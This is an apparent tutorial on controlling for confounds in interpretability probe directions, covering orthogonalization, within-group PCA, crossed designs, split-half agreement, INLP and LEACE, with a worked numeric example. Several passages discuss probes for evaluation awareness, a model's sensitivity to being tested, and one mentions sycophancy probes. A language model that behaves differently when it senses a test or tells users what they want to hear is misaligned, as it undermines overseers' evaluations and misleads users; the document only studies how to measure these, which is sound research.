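# Orthogonalization and within-group PCA as controls on probe directions in neural networks

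## Probe directions and the claims made about them

A probe direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal activations along which inputs with some property, such as positive sentiment, tend to score higher than inputs without it. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, have estimated such directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other concepts, and they often conclude that the network represents the concept along that direction. This conclusion can be wrong if there is a confound, a variable other than the concept that differs between the classes and could explain the result. For example, if the positive reviews in a dataset are longer than the negative ones, a direction that separates them may do so partly or entirely by length.

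Orthogonalization controls for a rival variable by removing the part of a probe direction that lies along it. Within-group principal component analysis (PCA) controls for differences between group averages by subtracting each group's average from its members, then finding the directions along which the remaining variation is greatest.

### Directions, scores and subspaces

For every input, each layer of a network computes a vector x of d numbers, called the activation. In language models, d is often in the thousands. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers. In logistic regression, a common choice, the probability that x belongs to the positive class is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The probe direction is w, usually rescaled to length one.

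The difference of means requires no training. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative classes, the direction is δ = μ₊ − μ₋, and an input with activation x has the score x·δ. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found this simple method among the best at detection in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance.

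Projection splits an activation x into a part along a direction and a remainder. For a unit vector u, the part along it is (x·u)u and the remainder is x − (x·u)u. The cosine of two vectors v and w, v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖), measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (perpendicular).

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, UUᵀx is the projection of x onto it. PCA builds a subspace from the data without using labels, by finding the direction in which the centred activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on. These principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Ablation replaces x with x − (x·u)u, where u is a unit vector, while the network is running,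 to test whether the output changes.

In practice, several of these methods tend to find similar directions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to look for a sentiment direction in GPT2-small. The difference-of-means direction had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with the logistic-regression direction and 0.946 with the first principal component, while a random direction stayed below 0.03 with all five. Such agreement gives some reassurance that the direction was estimated well, but less that it represents sentiment, because a confound in the shared training data would bias every method the same way.

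### An example with a known answer

Real activations have unlabeled axes, which makes it hard to see what a control has done. This example therefore uses three labeled coordinates, where coordinate 1 is the concept, coordinate 2 is text length and coordinate 3 is noise. Two classes of equal size have means (1, 2, 0) and (−1, −2, 0). Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1, 9 and 1.

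The difference of means is (2, 4, 0). Its component along the length axis is twice its component along the concept axis, so its cosine is 0.89 with the length axis and 0.45 with the concept axis.

Along any direction, AUROC here is Φ(m / (s√2)), where m is the gap between the two class means, s is the standard deviation within a class, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, because the positive's score minus the negative's is normal with mean m and variance 2s².

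| Direction | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept axis, (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Length axis, (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Difference of means, (1, 2, 0)/√5 | 4.47 | 2.72 | 0.88 |
| Best linear probe, (9, 2, 0)/√85 | 2.82 | 1.17 | 0.96 |

The best linear probe divides each coordinate's gap by its within-class variance, which gives (2, 4/9, 0), or (9, 2, 0) after rescaling. Because length is noisy, this probe gives it much less weight than the difference of means does. The remaining weight on length accounts for the probe's entire advantage over the concept axis, 0.96 against 0.92. A probe's training objective rewards using any coordinate that helps to separate the classes, so the highest-scoring direction mixes concept and length. The length axis alone scores 0.83, even though it has no concept component.

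### Within-group and between-group covariance

Both controls rest on one identity. Divide the inputs into groups, where group g holds a share p_g of them and has mean μ_g and covariance Σ_g, and let μ be the overall mean. Every deviation from the overall mean splits in two:

x − μ = (x − μ_g) + (μ_g − μ)

Multiply this vector by its own transpose and average over all inputs. The cross terms vanish, because deviations from a group's own mean average to zero inside that group. The total covariance T is therefore the sum of a within-group part W and a between-group part B:

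The total covariance of the activations is T = W + B, where W = Σ p_g Σ_g is the within-group covariance and B = Σ p_g (μ_g − μ)(μ_g − μ)ᵀ is the between-group covariance, with both sums over the groups g. Here p_g is the fraction of examples in group g, μ_g and Σ_g are that group's mean and covariance, and μ is the overall mean.

With two groups of equal size, the between-group covariance B equals δδᵀ/4, where δ is the difference of means, so all of it lies along δ. With k groups, it spans at most k − 1 dimensions.

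In the example, with the two classes as the groups, W has variances 1, 9 and 1 and no covariances. B adds 1 to the variance of the concept coordinate, 4 to the variance of length, and a covariance of 2 between them, so the total variances are 2, 13 and 1. Concept and length are uncorrelated within each class, but they correlate at 0.39 in the pooled data, only because the class means differ on both. Ordinary PCA on the pooled data does badly here because it ranks directions by variance, and length has most of the variance. Its first component is about (0.17, 0.98, 0), within 10 degrees of the length axis.

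Within-group PCA centres each group, which removes the between-group variation B, and then takes the principal components of the within-group variation W. Orthogonalization instead removes a confound direction from the probe direction. A common confound direction is the difference between the means of two nuisance groups, such as long and short texts, and removing it gives both groups the same average probe score. The total variation T doesn't depend on how the inputs are grouped, but its division into W and B does, so a result from either control is hard to interpret without knowing whether the groups were classes of the concept or groups of a confound.

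### Four claims

Someone who reports a direction for a concept may be claiming that the concept can be read from the activations (decodability), that the direction tracks the concept rather than a confound (specificity), that the concept occupies one axis or a subspace of stated size (dimension), or that the network relies on the direction to produce its output (use). Papers often don't distinguish these claims. Orthogonalization and within-group PCA were designed to test specificity, and they also help assess dimension. Testing decodability requires a held-out score and a baseline, and testing use requires an intervention.

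Early papers compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on random representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a baseline that tests the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it from the activations of the language model ELMo. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing them. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe was about as accurate on real tags, at 97.3 percent, but it scored 92.8 percent on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

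*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but disputes the control task, because it gives "love" a single tag when the word can be a noun or a verb in English. The task therefore hardly resembles language, and a pure memorizer solves it best. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still use selectivity as their definition of decodability in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) points out that selectivity transfers less easily to a difference of means, because that direction is not trained on the data it scores, so a probe's capacity to memorize is irrelevant. Noël randomizes the direction as well as the labels.

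Random word tags carry no information about length or topic, so a probe can be highly selective against them and still be tracking either one. Ruling out a confound requires a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control probes train on real labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 of the real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

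Some datasets make it impossible to test whether a probe direction is specific to the concept it is said to represent. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the model Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems, and reached 100 percent accuracy. After they subtracted what a linear model could predict from dataset, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, or chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. That conclusion is hard to support because each kind of problem came from its own dataset, so subtracting what dataset predicts also removes the class means. Accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the probes had detected format or reasoning. The paper's warning about confounded datasets still stands.

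A probe direction can be stable without being specific to the concept it is meant to represent. Noël built directions for evaluation awareness, a model's sensitivity to being tested, from prompts that announce a test and prompts that read as ordinary use. With one pair of wordings, directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995. The cosine fell to 0.3749 between directions built from different pairs of wordings around identical task text, so the direction largely reflected the phrasing.

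How many dimensions a concept seems to occupy depends largely on whether one looks at averages or at individual inputs. Tigges and colleagues concluded that a single direction mostly captures sentiment. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote 221 events in positive and negative versions, each in four tones and for four audiences, and took the difference in activation within each pair. Averaged over unseen events, these differences aligned with a shared sentiment direction at a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 across three models. For a typical single pair, though, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the difference's squared length, and removing it left 83 to 91 percent of the length. Both results can be true because averaging cancels what is specific to one event. The remainder was not all noise, since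 a simple classifier could still recover tone and audience from it more often than with shuffled labels. Du and colleagues were in effect orthogonalizing against the concept's own direction. Within-class PCA addresses the same question by showing how members of one class still differ, but it cannot establish on its own whether those differences belong to the concept.

More than one subspace can contain the same concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, estimated a gender subspace in the language model BERT by logistic regression and by LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Both subspaces kept all the gender information that a linear classifier could find in the full activations. Almost no gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a good deal remained outside the logistic-regression subspace. It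 would therefore be a mistake to call the logistic-regression subspace "the" gender subspace.

Neither control can establish that a model uses a direction, since both are arithmetic on stored activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but only an intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal, under the conditions tested. Tigges and colleagues intervened by ablating their sentiment direction, which removed 76 percent of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

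Other directions fare worse. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a true/false probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Ablating features that aligned with the probe and ranked high for their influence on the output flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Ablating an equal number of features that only aligned with the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. Part of that gap arises because the influential features were chosen for their effect on the same output. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, with 28 features in each set, the three figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 percent.

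## Choosing the confounds and estimating their directions

Orthogonalization can remove a confound only after someone has named it and estimated its direction, so the first step is to list everything besides the concept that differs between the classes. The usual candidates are length, topic, format, sentiment and prompt wording. A classifier trained on the text alone, without the network's activations, can help find others. It takes little compute, and its largest weights show which words separate the classes.

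Noël ran this check on 400 prompts that several studies use to score probes for evaluation awareness. A classifier that only counted how often each word appeared separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, and "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use, because the test prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the rest were real user requests. Format and source therefore belong at the top of the list of confounds for this dataset, well above length.

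The text classifier's score is also a better reference point than chance. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies came within 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC of probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This leaves little of the probes' performance that only the activations could explain, though it doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording, since sycophancy itself shows up in the words of a reply. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares its best probe, which scored 0.97, with a surface-feature baseline that scored 17 points lower.

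Matching the classes on one confound can leave the others in place. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which compares reasoning with memorization, matching texts by length cut the accuracy of a length-only classifier from about 0.965 to 0.6475. A word-frequency classifier still reached 0.96 on the matched texts.

The list of confounds has to come from the dataset, because a probe can pick up an attribute that has no natural link to the concept. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used Amazon reviews, where writers refer to themselves about equally often in negative and positive reviews. Klein resampled the training data so that first-person wording went with negative sentiment 90 percent of the time. Adding or removing a first-person reference then moved the sentiment score by a median of 12 to 17 percent of the gap between the classes. Negation, which accompanies negative sentiment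 in natural reviews, moved it by only 5 to 6 percent under the same training correlation. With balanced training data, the systematic shifts mostly disappeared.

The data used to score a probe needs the same scrutiny as the data used to build it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction from 16 matched pairs of prompts, one addressed to a model talking to a real user and the other to a model talking to an AI evaluator. They then scored it on user conversations from one dataset and benchmark questions from another. The best layer separated the two classes with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, but the classes also differed in source and format, and matching the prompts used to build the direction did not control for those differences.

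### Data that isolates one confound

The most direct way to estimate a confound direction is to write each text in two versions that differ only in the confound, subtract one version's activation from the other's, and average the differences. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share. This works well when the confound is easy to edit. For biographies of surgeons and nurses, Klein had a language model swap pronouns, gendered nouns and first names, and two judge models accepted 93 percent of the edits as changing gender and nothing else important.

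Negation was harder to isolate because replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" removes the negation but may also sharpen the opinion. The judges accepted 58 percent of these edits. Two language models then reread the accepted edits and rated 12 to 22 percent of them as broken or as changing the opinion, its intensity or a fact. Length is also hard to isolate because a longer version of a text usually has more content.

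Where clean edits are impossible, a crossed design can balance the concept instead. Sort the texts into four cells by concept (+ or −) and by confound (long or short, say), and take the difference between long and short separately within each class. The confound direction is the average of the two differences:

c = ½[(μ₊,long − μ₊,short) + (μ₋,long − μ₋,short)]

Each class contributes equally to both sides of the subtraction, so c cannot include a difference between the classes merely because one class has more long texts.

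Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used this design to separate whether a model's answer is correct from whether the model judges it to be correct. The two usually agree, so an ordinary contrast between correct and incorrect answers can mix them. Lu estimated a direction for each with the other balanced, then tested the directions on conflict cases, where the model rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one. A direction built from correctness labels alone ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones in all eight tests on a new domain. The design's drawback is that conflict cases can be scarce. Lu kept only questions with confident judgements and at least one right and one wrong answer, so the results describe only that subset.

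Estimating a confound's direction from a separate dataset avoids the need for conflict cases. In a sentiment study of product reviews, for example, one could estimate a length direction from long and short passages with no sentiment. A later section describes researchers who took confound directions from neutral text. Such text is plentiful and unlikely to contain the concept, but the direction may not transfer, because length could shift activations differently in encyclopedia articles than in reviews. Researchers should therefore check that the direction also predicts length in the reviews.

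Estimating the confound's direction on the concept's own data is riskier if that data is unbalanced. Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) by training probes for an attribute that was absent from the representation. Accuracy was about 50 percent when the attribute was uncorrelated with another feature that was present, and rose with the correlation because the probes were using that other feature.

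In the three-coordinate example from the previous section, splitting all texts at the median length and taking the difference of means gives a direction of about (0.99, 5.81, 0). This direction is tilted 10 degrees towards the concept axis because the long half contains more positive texts, so removing it would also remove some of the concept. The crossed formula gives a direction with no concept component.

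This makes some published results hard to interpret. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) estimated a length direction by regressing sequence length on activations. In that study, the specious claims about research methods were systematically shorter than the plausible ones. Projecting out the length direction lowered the probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.79, but the drop could come from removing length information or from removing part of the concept.

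A placebo concept helps detect confounds that nobody thought to list. It is a contrast built in the same way as the concept's, but about something that should not matter. For evaluation awareness, one might contrast prompts that announce a translation service with prompts that don't, keeping the announcement as long and as formal as the one about a test. If the placebo direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones as well as the concept direction does, the way the contrasts were built probably accounts for the result. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the same logic in causal inference, where researchers look for an effect in a setting that should not produce one. A placebo cannot identify the responsible confound, so it works best alongside matched pairs or a crossed design. Klein also used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with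 synonyms and moved scores by a median of 1 to 6 percent of the class gap. This gives a baseline for the effect of editing a text.

### How much prompt wording matters

Prompt wording is an easy confound to overlook because every prompt has some wording. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing. Each of the 36 pairs gave one difference-of-means direction. The task text was identical throughout, so only the framing could make the directions differ. Each direction's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, measured on the 400 prompts described above.

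Noël then asked whether larger models score higher, as a researcher might when studying whether evaluation awareness grows with scale. Three of the pairs used the same test framing, a trial monitored by human supervisors, and differed only in the framing for ordinary use. On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they gave three different answers:

| Framing for ordinary use | Correlation between score and log model size |
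|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | +0.94 |
| A production service answering an application | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | −0.82 |

Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 gave a negative one. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) had reported a positive relationship with scale, and Manek (2026) had reported a negative one. Both published correlations fall within Noël's range.

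Because a correlation over four models could be noise, Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776 across the 36 pairs, so the trend for a given pair is fairly repeatable for these four models, though this can't show that it would hold for others. The correlations also ranged from clearly negative to nearly +1 in two further model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

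The directions also differed, which is why the previous section reported a cosine of 0.3749 between pairs of framings. Only 27.3 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, while 39.9 percent was specific to the test framing and 31.5 percent to the framing for ordinary use. One task was enough to recover a pair's direction at a cosine of 0.9925, so collecting more tasks under the same wording would mostly give a more precise estimate of the direction for that wording.

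The model accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance in the score. Much of the rest arose because different framings ranked the models differently. This interaction between models and framings was 13.4 times as large as the one between models and tasks. The model's share varied with the models compared, from 3.2 percent for Qwen3 to 13.1 percent for OLMo-2, but it was small each time. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine pairs of framings, if models differ as much as they appear to in the published scores.

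A confound direction built from prompts can also depend too much on their wording. If the "formal tone" direction comes from a single phrasing, projecting it out may remove the effect of that phrasing and leave formal tone in place. Averaging the directions from several phrasings is safer.

Noël also scored a content-free direction, meaning one that keeps every step of the construction except the concept. Manek had released 204 questions, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped, and had built a direction by averaging the difference aᵢ − bᵢ between the two activations. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

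d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

The flips break the link between the direction and evaluation awareness but leave the questions, the averaging and the search for the best layer unchanged. Across four models and two prompt formats, the content-free direction reached 70 to 116 percent of the published score, beating it in two of the eight cases. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average for one model under one format and for two other models under the other, so no model met that threshold under both. The models may still represent being tested, but these scores are weak evidence that they do, because almost any direction will separate prompts that differ so much in format.

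### Split-half agreement and attenuation

Any direction estimated from a finite sample contains noise. Split-half agreement measures how much. It is the cosine between the directions estimated from two random halves of the data, averaged over many splits. Related texts, such as several reviews of one restaurant, should stay in the same half so that they do not inflate the agreement.

For a difference of means, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a simple formula. Suppose there are n examples per class in d dimensions, the true class means are a distance δ apart, and each coordinate varies independently within a class with standard deviation σ. An estimate from half the data equals the true difference plus noise, with variance 4σ²/n in each coordinate. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the expected dot product of the two estimates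 is still δ². Their expected squared lengths, however, grow to δ² + 4dσ²/n. Dividing gives

expected agreement ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

Varshney measured values of ρ between 33 and 61 in a small Qwen model with d = 1,536, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. The formula gives agreements of 0.978 to 0.994 for these values. For a subtler confound with ρ = 4 and the same amount of data, the expected agreement is only 0.40.

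Noise also shrinks the cosine between two different directions, an effect called attenuation. Suppose a sentiment direction has a split-half agreement r_s and a length direction has r_l. The correction is

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r_s × r_l)

For example, suppose r_s is 0.90, r_l is 0.40, and a sentiment direction estimated from one half of the data has a cosine of 0.30 with a length direction estimated from the other half. Dividing 0.30 by the square root of r_s × r_l, which is 0.60, gives a corrected cosine of 0.50.

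The agreements must come from samples of the same size as those used to estimate the directions being compared. If the cosine of 0.30 had come from two full datasets, the half-sample agreements would first need to be raised to 0.95 and 0.57 with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r). The corrected cosine would then be 0.41. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) divides a correlation from pooled data by half-sample reliabilities without this step, so it treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a calibrated estimate.

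The correction assumes that the noise averages to zero, that the errors in the two directions are independent, and that nothing shifts all the measurements together. It is also unstable when an agreement is close to zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied the equivalent correction to correlations between two measures of how hard images are to classify, and got values above 1 in magnitude for 70 of 100 image classes. They therefore correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* calls an effect unresolvable when its reliability is below 0.3. A small cosine with a direction that noisy should not count as evidence that the two directions are unrelated.

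Dividing a cosine by the split-half agreement changes it very little when agreement is high. Noël reports a cosine of 0.3749 and, under one pair of framings, a split-half agreement of 0.9995, so the corrected cosine is still 0.375. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain why directions from different framings disagree.

### Stable directions that follow sentence length

High split-half agreement shows that a direction is repeatable, but the repeatable part may be a confound. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, collected 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, covering 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement, keeping each topic within one half.

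With last-token activations, agreement was highest for the English directions, at 0.737 to 0.870 across four models. It was 0.589 to 0.762 for Hausa and 0.101 to 0.399 for Yoruba. Probes classified sentiment better than chance in all three languages, but above-chance accuracy does not guarantee a repeatable direction. In one model, the Yoruba direction had an agreement of 0.101, although a probe at the same layer was 62.5 percent accurate.

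Said and colleagues also estimated a length direction. They averaged the pleased and annoyed activations within each pair to balance sentiment, then contrasted pairs above the median word count with pairs below it. They rejected any layer where the length direction had an absolute cosine of 0.15 or more with the sentiment direction. Without that rule, they would have chosen layer 2 of the model AfroLlama for Yoruba when averaging over all tokens. That layer's agreement was 0.943, better than any of the last-token results, but its sentiment direction was almost exactly the length direction, with a cosine of 0.997.

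The averaging may be part of the cause. Said and colleagues included special tokens in the average, and in many language models the first token has an unusually large activation. Its share of the average shrinks as a text gets longer, which would produce a strong and very stable length signal. Noël dropped that token before averaging, which is generally a sensible precaution.

The cutoff of 0.15 is a judgement call. When Said and colleagues varied it from 0.10 to 0.25, the chosen layer, or whether a layer was available, changed in 8 of 24 combinations of model, language and token method. A paper that uses such a rule should therefore report the cutoff.

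Their data also shows that the attenuation formula can give impossible results when errors are not independent. They translated the Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the resulting sentiment directions with those from the original messages. All 15 cosines exceeded the maximum that the formula calculates from the agreements. In one Hausa case, the cosine was 0.889 and the maximum was 0.814, so the corrected cosine would be an impossible 1.09. The back-translated messages came from the originals, so the two sets shared much of their noise.

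### Checks before removing a confound direction

A confound direction should predict the confound on held-out texts, preferably from the concept dataset. AUROC is a suitable measure when the confound is defined by two groups, such as long and short texts. For length in words, the correlation between length and score is more informative. If the direction predicts the confound poorly, removing it will do little to control the confound, and a probe that still works after the removal gives little evidence that it doesn't rely on the confound.

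The estimated confound direction should also be stable across halves of the data and across ways of building it. Noël's directions would be stable across halves but not across wordings. If the estimates agree poorly, much of what gets removed is noise, and most of the confound remains.

Finally, the direction should not predict the concept when the confound is held fixed. This can be tested by grouping the texts by length, computing the AUROC for the concept within each group, and averaging the distances from 0.5. Klein uses the same calculation with the roles reversed, to test whether a concept score depends on a confound. In the three-coordinate example, the direction from the median split separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.92 among texts of exactly equal length, because only the concept then varies along it, while the direction from the crossed formula scores 0.50. Real texts rarely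 have exactly equal lengths. In a wide group, the positive texts may still be longer on average, so even a clean length direction can score above 0.5. Narrow groups, or pairs matched on length, avoid this.

A direction can fail this last check even when it was estimated well. In restaurant reviews, Klein found cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the directions for opinions about the service and about the food, even though the food direction came from comparisons that held the opinion of the service fixed. The network may represent the two in overlapping directions, perhaps because both involve approval. If so, better data would not separate them. Removing the food direction would also remove much of the service direction.

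## Orthogonalizing a direction and testing what remains

Once the confound directions have passed these checks, orthogonalization takes five steps:

1. Split the texts into a training set and a held-out set, keeping related texts together.
2. On the training set, estimate the probe direction w and the confound directions, and make the confound directions the columns of a matrix C.
3. Use a singular value decomposition of C to find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, and make them the columns of a matrix Q. The projection onto the subspace is P = QQᵀ.
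4. Subtract the projection of w from w. This gives w′ = (I − P)w, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Rescale w′ to length one and score each held-out text by x·w′.

With a single confound direction c of length one, step 4 is w′ = w − (w·c)c. Rescaling w′ does not change the AUROC, but the length of w′ before rescaling is worth recording because, if w had length one, the squared length of w′ is the share of w that lay outside the confound subspace. When that share is very small, w′ may be mostly estimation noise.

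In the three-coordinate example, removing the length axis from the difference of means, (2, 4, 0), leaves (2, 0, 0). Only 20 percent of the vector's squared norm remains, but AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.92. The difference of means weights length twice as heavily as the concept, although length is three times as noisy within a class, so dropping it removes more noise than information. The best probe, (9, 2, 0), scores higher, at 0.96, because it keeps a small, useful weight on length. Orthogonalizing it also leaves only the concept axis, so its AUROC falls to 0.92. Orthogonalization can therefore raise or lower AUROC, depending on how much weight the original direction gave the confound.

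An error in the confound direction carries over into the result. For example, the median-split length direction from the previous section, (0.99, 5.81, 0), points partly along the concept. Removing it from the difference of means leaves about (1.28, −0.22, 0), with an AUROC of 0.80. The remaining direction has lost some of its concept component and now has a negative weight on length, so longer texts score lower within a class.

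### Editing the direction, editing the activations and refitting

Instead of editing the direction, one can remove the confound subspace from every activation and keep the original probe. This looks like a separate test, but it gives identical scores because I − P is symmetric:

((I − P)x)·w = xᵀ(I − P)w = x·w′

For a linear probe with fixed weights, projecting a direction out of the inputs gives the same predictions as projecting it out of the weights, so a paper that reports both has run the same check twice. Projecting the weights is still useful for inspecting a probe. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) removed gender from a classifier that predicts professions from word counts, and applied the projection to the weights to see which words' weights changed most. The top four were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", though some words further down had no obvious connection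 to gender.

Either edit can shift the average score, so the probe's old threshold may misclassify many texts even if the probe still ranks them well. Anyone reporting accuracy should reset the threshold on training data.

Refitting means training a new probe on the edited activations (I − P)x. The new probe can use directions that the old one didn't, so refitting tests whether any linear probe can separate the classes using only the part of the activations outside the confound subspace. This is the test needed to claim that the concept is decodable apart from the confound. A claim about a specific direction requires editing that direction instead and checking whether it still separates the classes without its confound component.

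If the training data stays the same, refitting a difference of means gives the edited direction again, because the edited class means differ by (I − P)μ₊ − (I − P)μ₋ = (I − P)δ. Refitting is a different test only for probes such as logistic regression, which also account for the variation within classes.

### Removing several confound directions

The result of subtracting confound directions one at a time can depend on the order. Suppose the example also has a formality direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with length. Removing length and then formality from (2, 4, 0) leaves (2, 0, 0). The reverse order leaves (2, 0, −1.92), whose AUROC is only 0.85. That vector has a cosine of −0.55 with the formality direction, because subtracting length reintroduced a formality component.

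Joint removal avoids this by projecting out the plane that the two directions span, which leaves (2, 0, 0) regardless of their order. The Gram–Schmidt procedure gives the same answer if it makes the confound directions perpendicular to each other before processing w. Its results are misleading when researchers apply it to a list of concepts of equal standing, because the first concept keeps everything it shares with the others, while each later one loses its overlap with those before it.

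Joint removal takes away more of w as the number of directions grows. Removing k random directions from a space of d dimensions removes, on average, k/d of the squared length of w. This loss is negligible for ten directions out of 4,000 but large for several hundred out of 768. If two directions are estimates of the same confound, they differ mostly by noise, and joint removal takes out that noise direction too. Dropping directions with very small singular values in step 3 prevents this.

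### Iterative nullspace projection

A confound may affect more directions than those already estimated. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, searches for them automatically. It trains a linear classifier to predict the confound, removes the classifier's weight direction from the activations, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the combined result is itself a projection, which is not true of successive projections in general.

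Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with a male bias from words with a female bias. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after 10 rounds and 49.3 percent after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7 percent. However, a small neural network could still separate the two groups with 85.0 percent accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, so INLP had removed only the gender information a linear classifier could use.

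INLP often needs many rounds because each round removes the direction of a classifier's weights, which usually differs from the direction between the group means. In the example, if the property to remove is the class itself, projecting out the best probe, (9, 2, 0), leaves a gap between the class means along the perpendicular direction (−2, 9, 0), where AUROC is still 0.80. Removing the difference of means instead closes the gap between the class means in every direction.

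Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared the two approaches on word vectors. A single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

### Least-squares concept erasure

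Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier trained with any convex loss, such as the usual loss for logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the means equal with the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, of any edit that multiplies them by a matrix and adds a constant.

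LEACE first subtracts the overall mean and whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. It then finds the part of each whitened activation that lies along the directions correlated with the confound's labels, reverses the whitening on that part, and subtracts it from the original activation. For a confound with two groups, these steps reduce to one formula:

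r(x) = x − c · [cᵀT⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀT⁻¹c]

Here c is the difference between the two group means, T is the total covariance and μ is the overall mean. An ordinary projection also subtracts a multiple of c, but it calculates the multiple from the dot product c·x. LEACE uses T⁻¹c instead of c in that calculation. T⁻¹c is the direction that best predicts the group by least squares, so LEACE subtracts more from activations that look more like members of one group.

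The LEACE matrix is generally not symmetric, so the one-line proof above needs a change. Applying a fixed probe w to LEACE-edited activations is equivalent to scoring the original activations with w multiplied by the *transpose* of that matrix. Multiplying w by the matrix itself gives a different direction, which may still overlap with c.

LEACE removes few dimensions. To erase 18 part-of-speech categories from one layer of BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still beat the majority-class baseline afterward.

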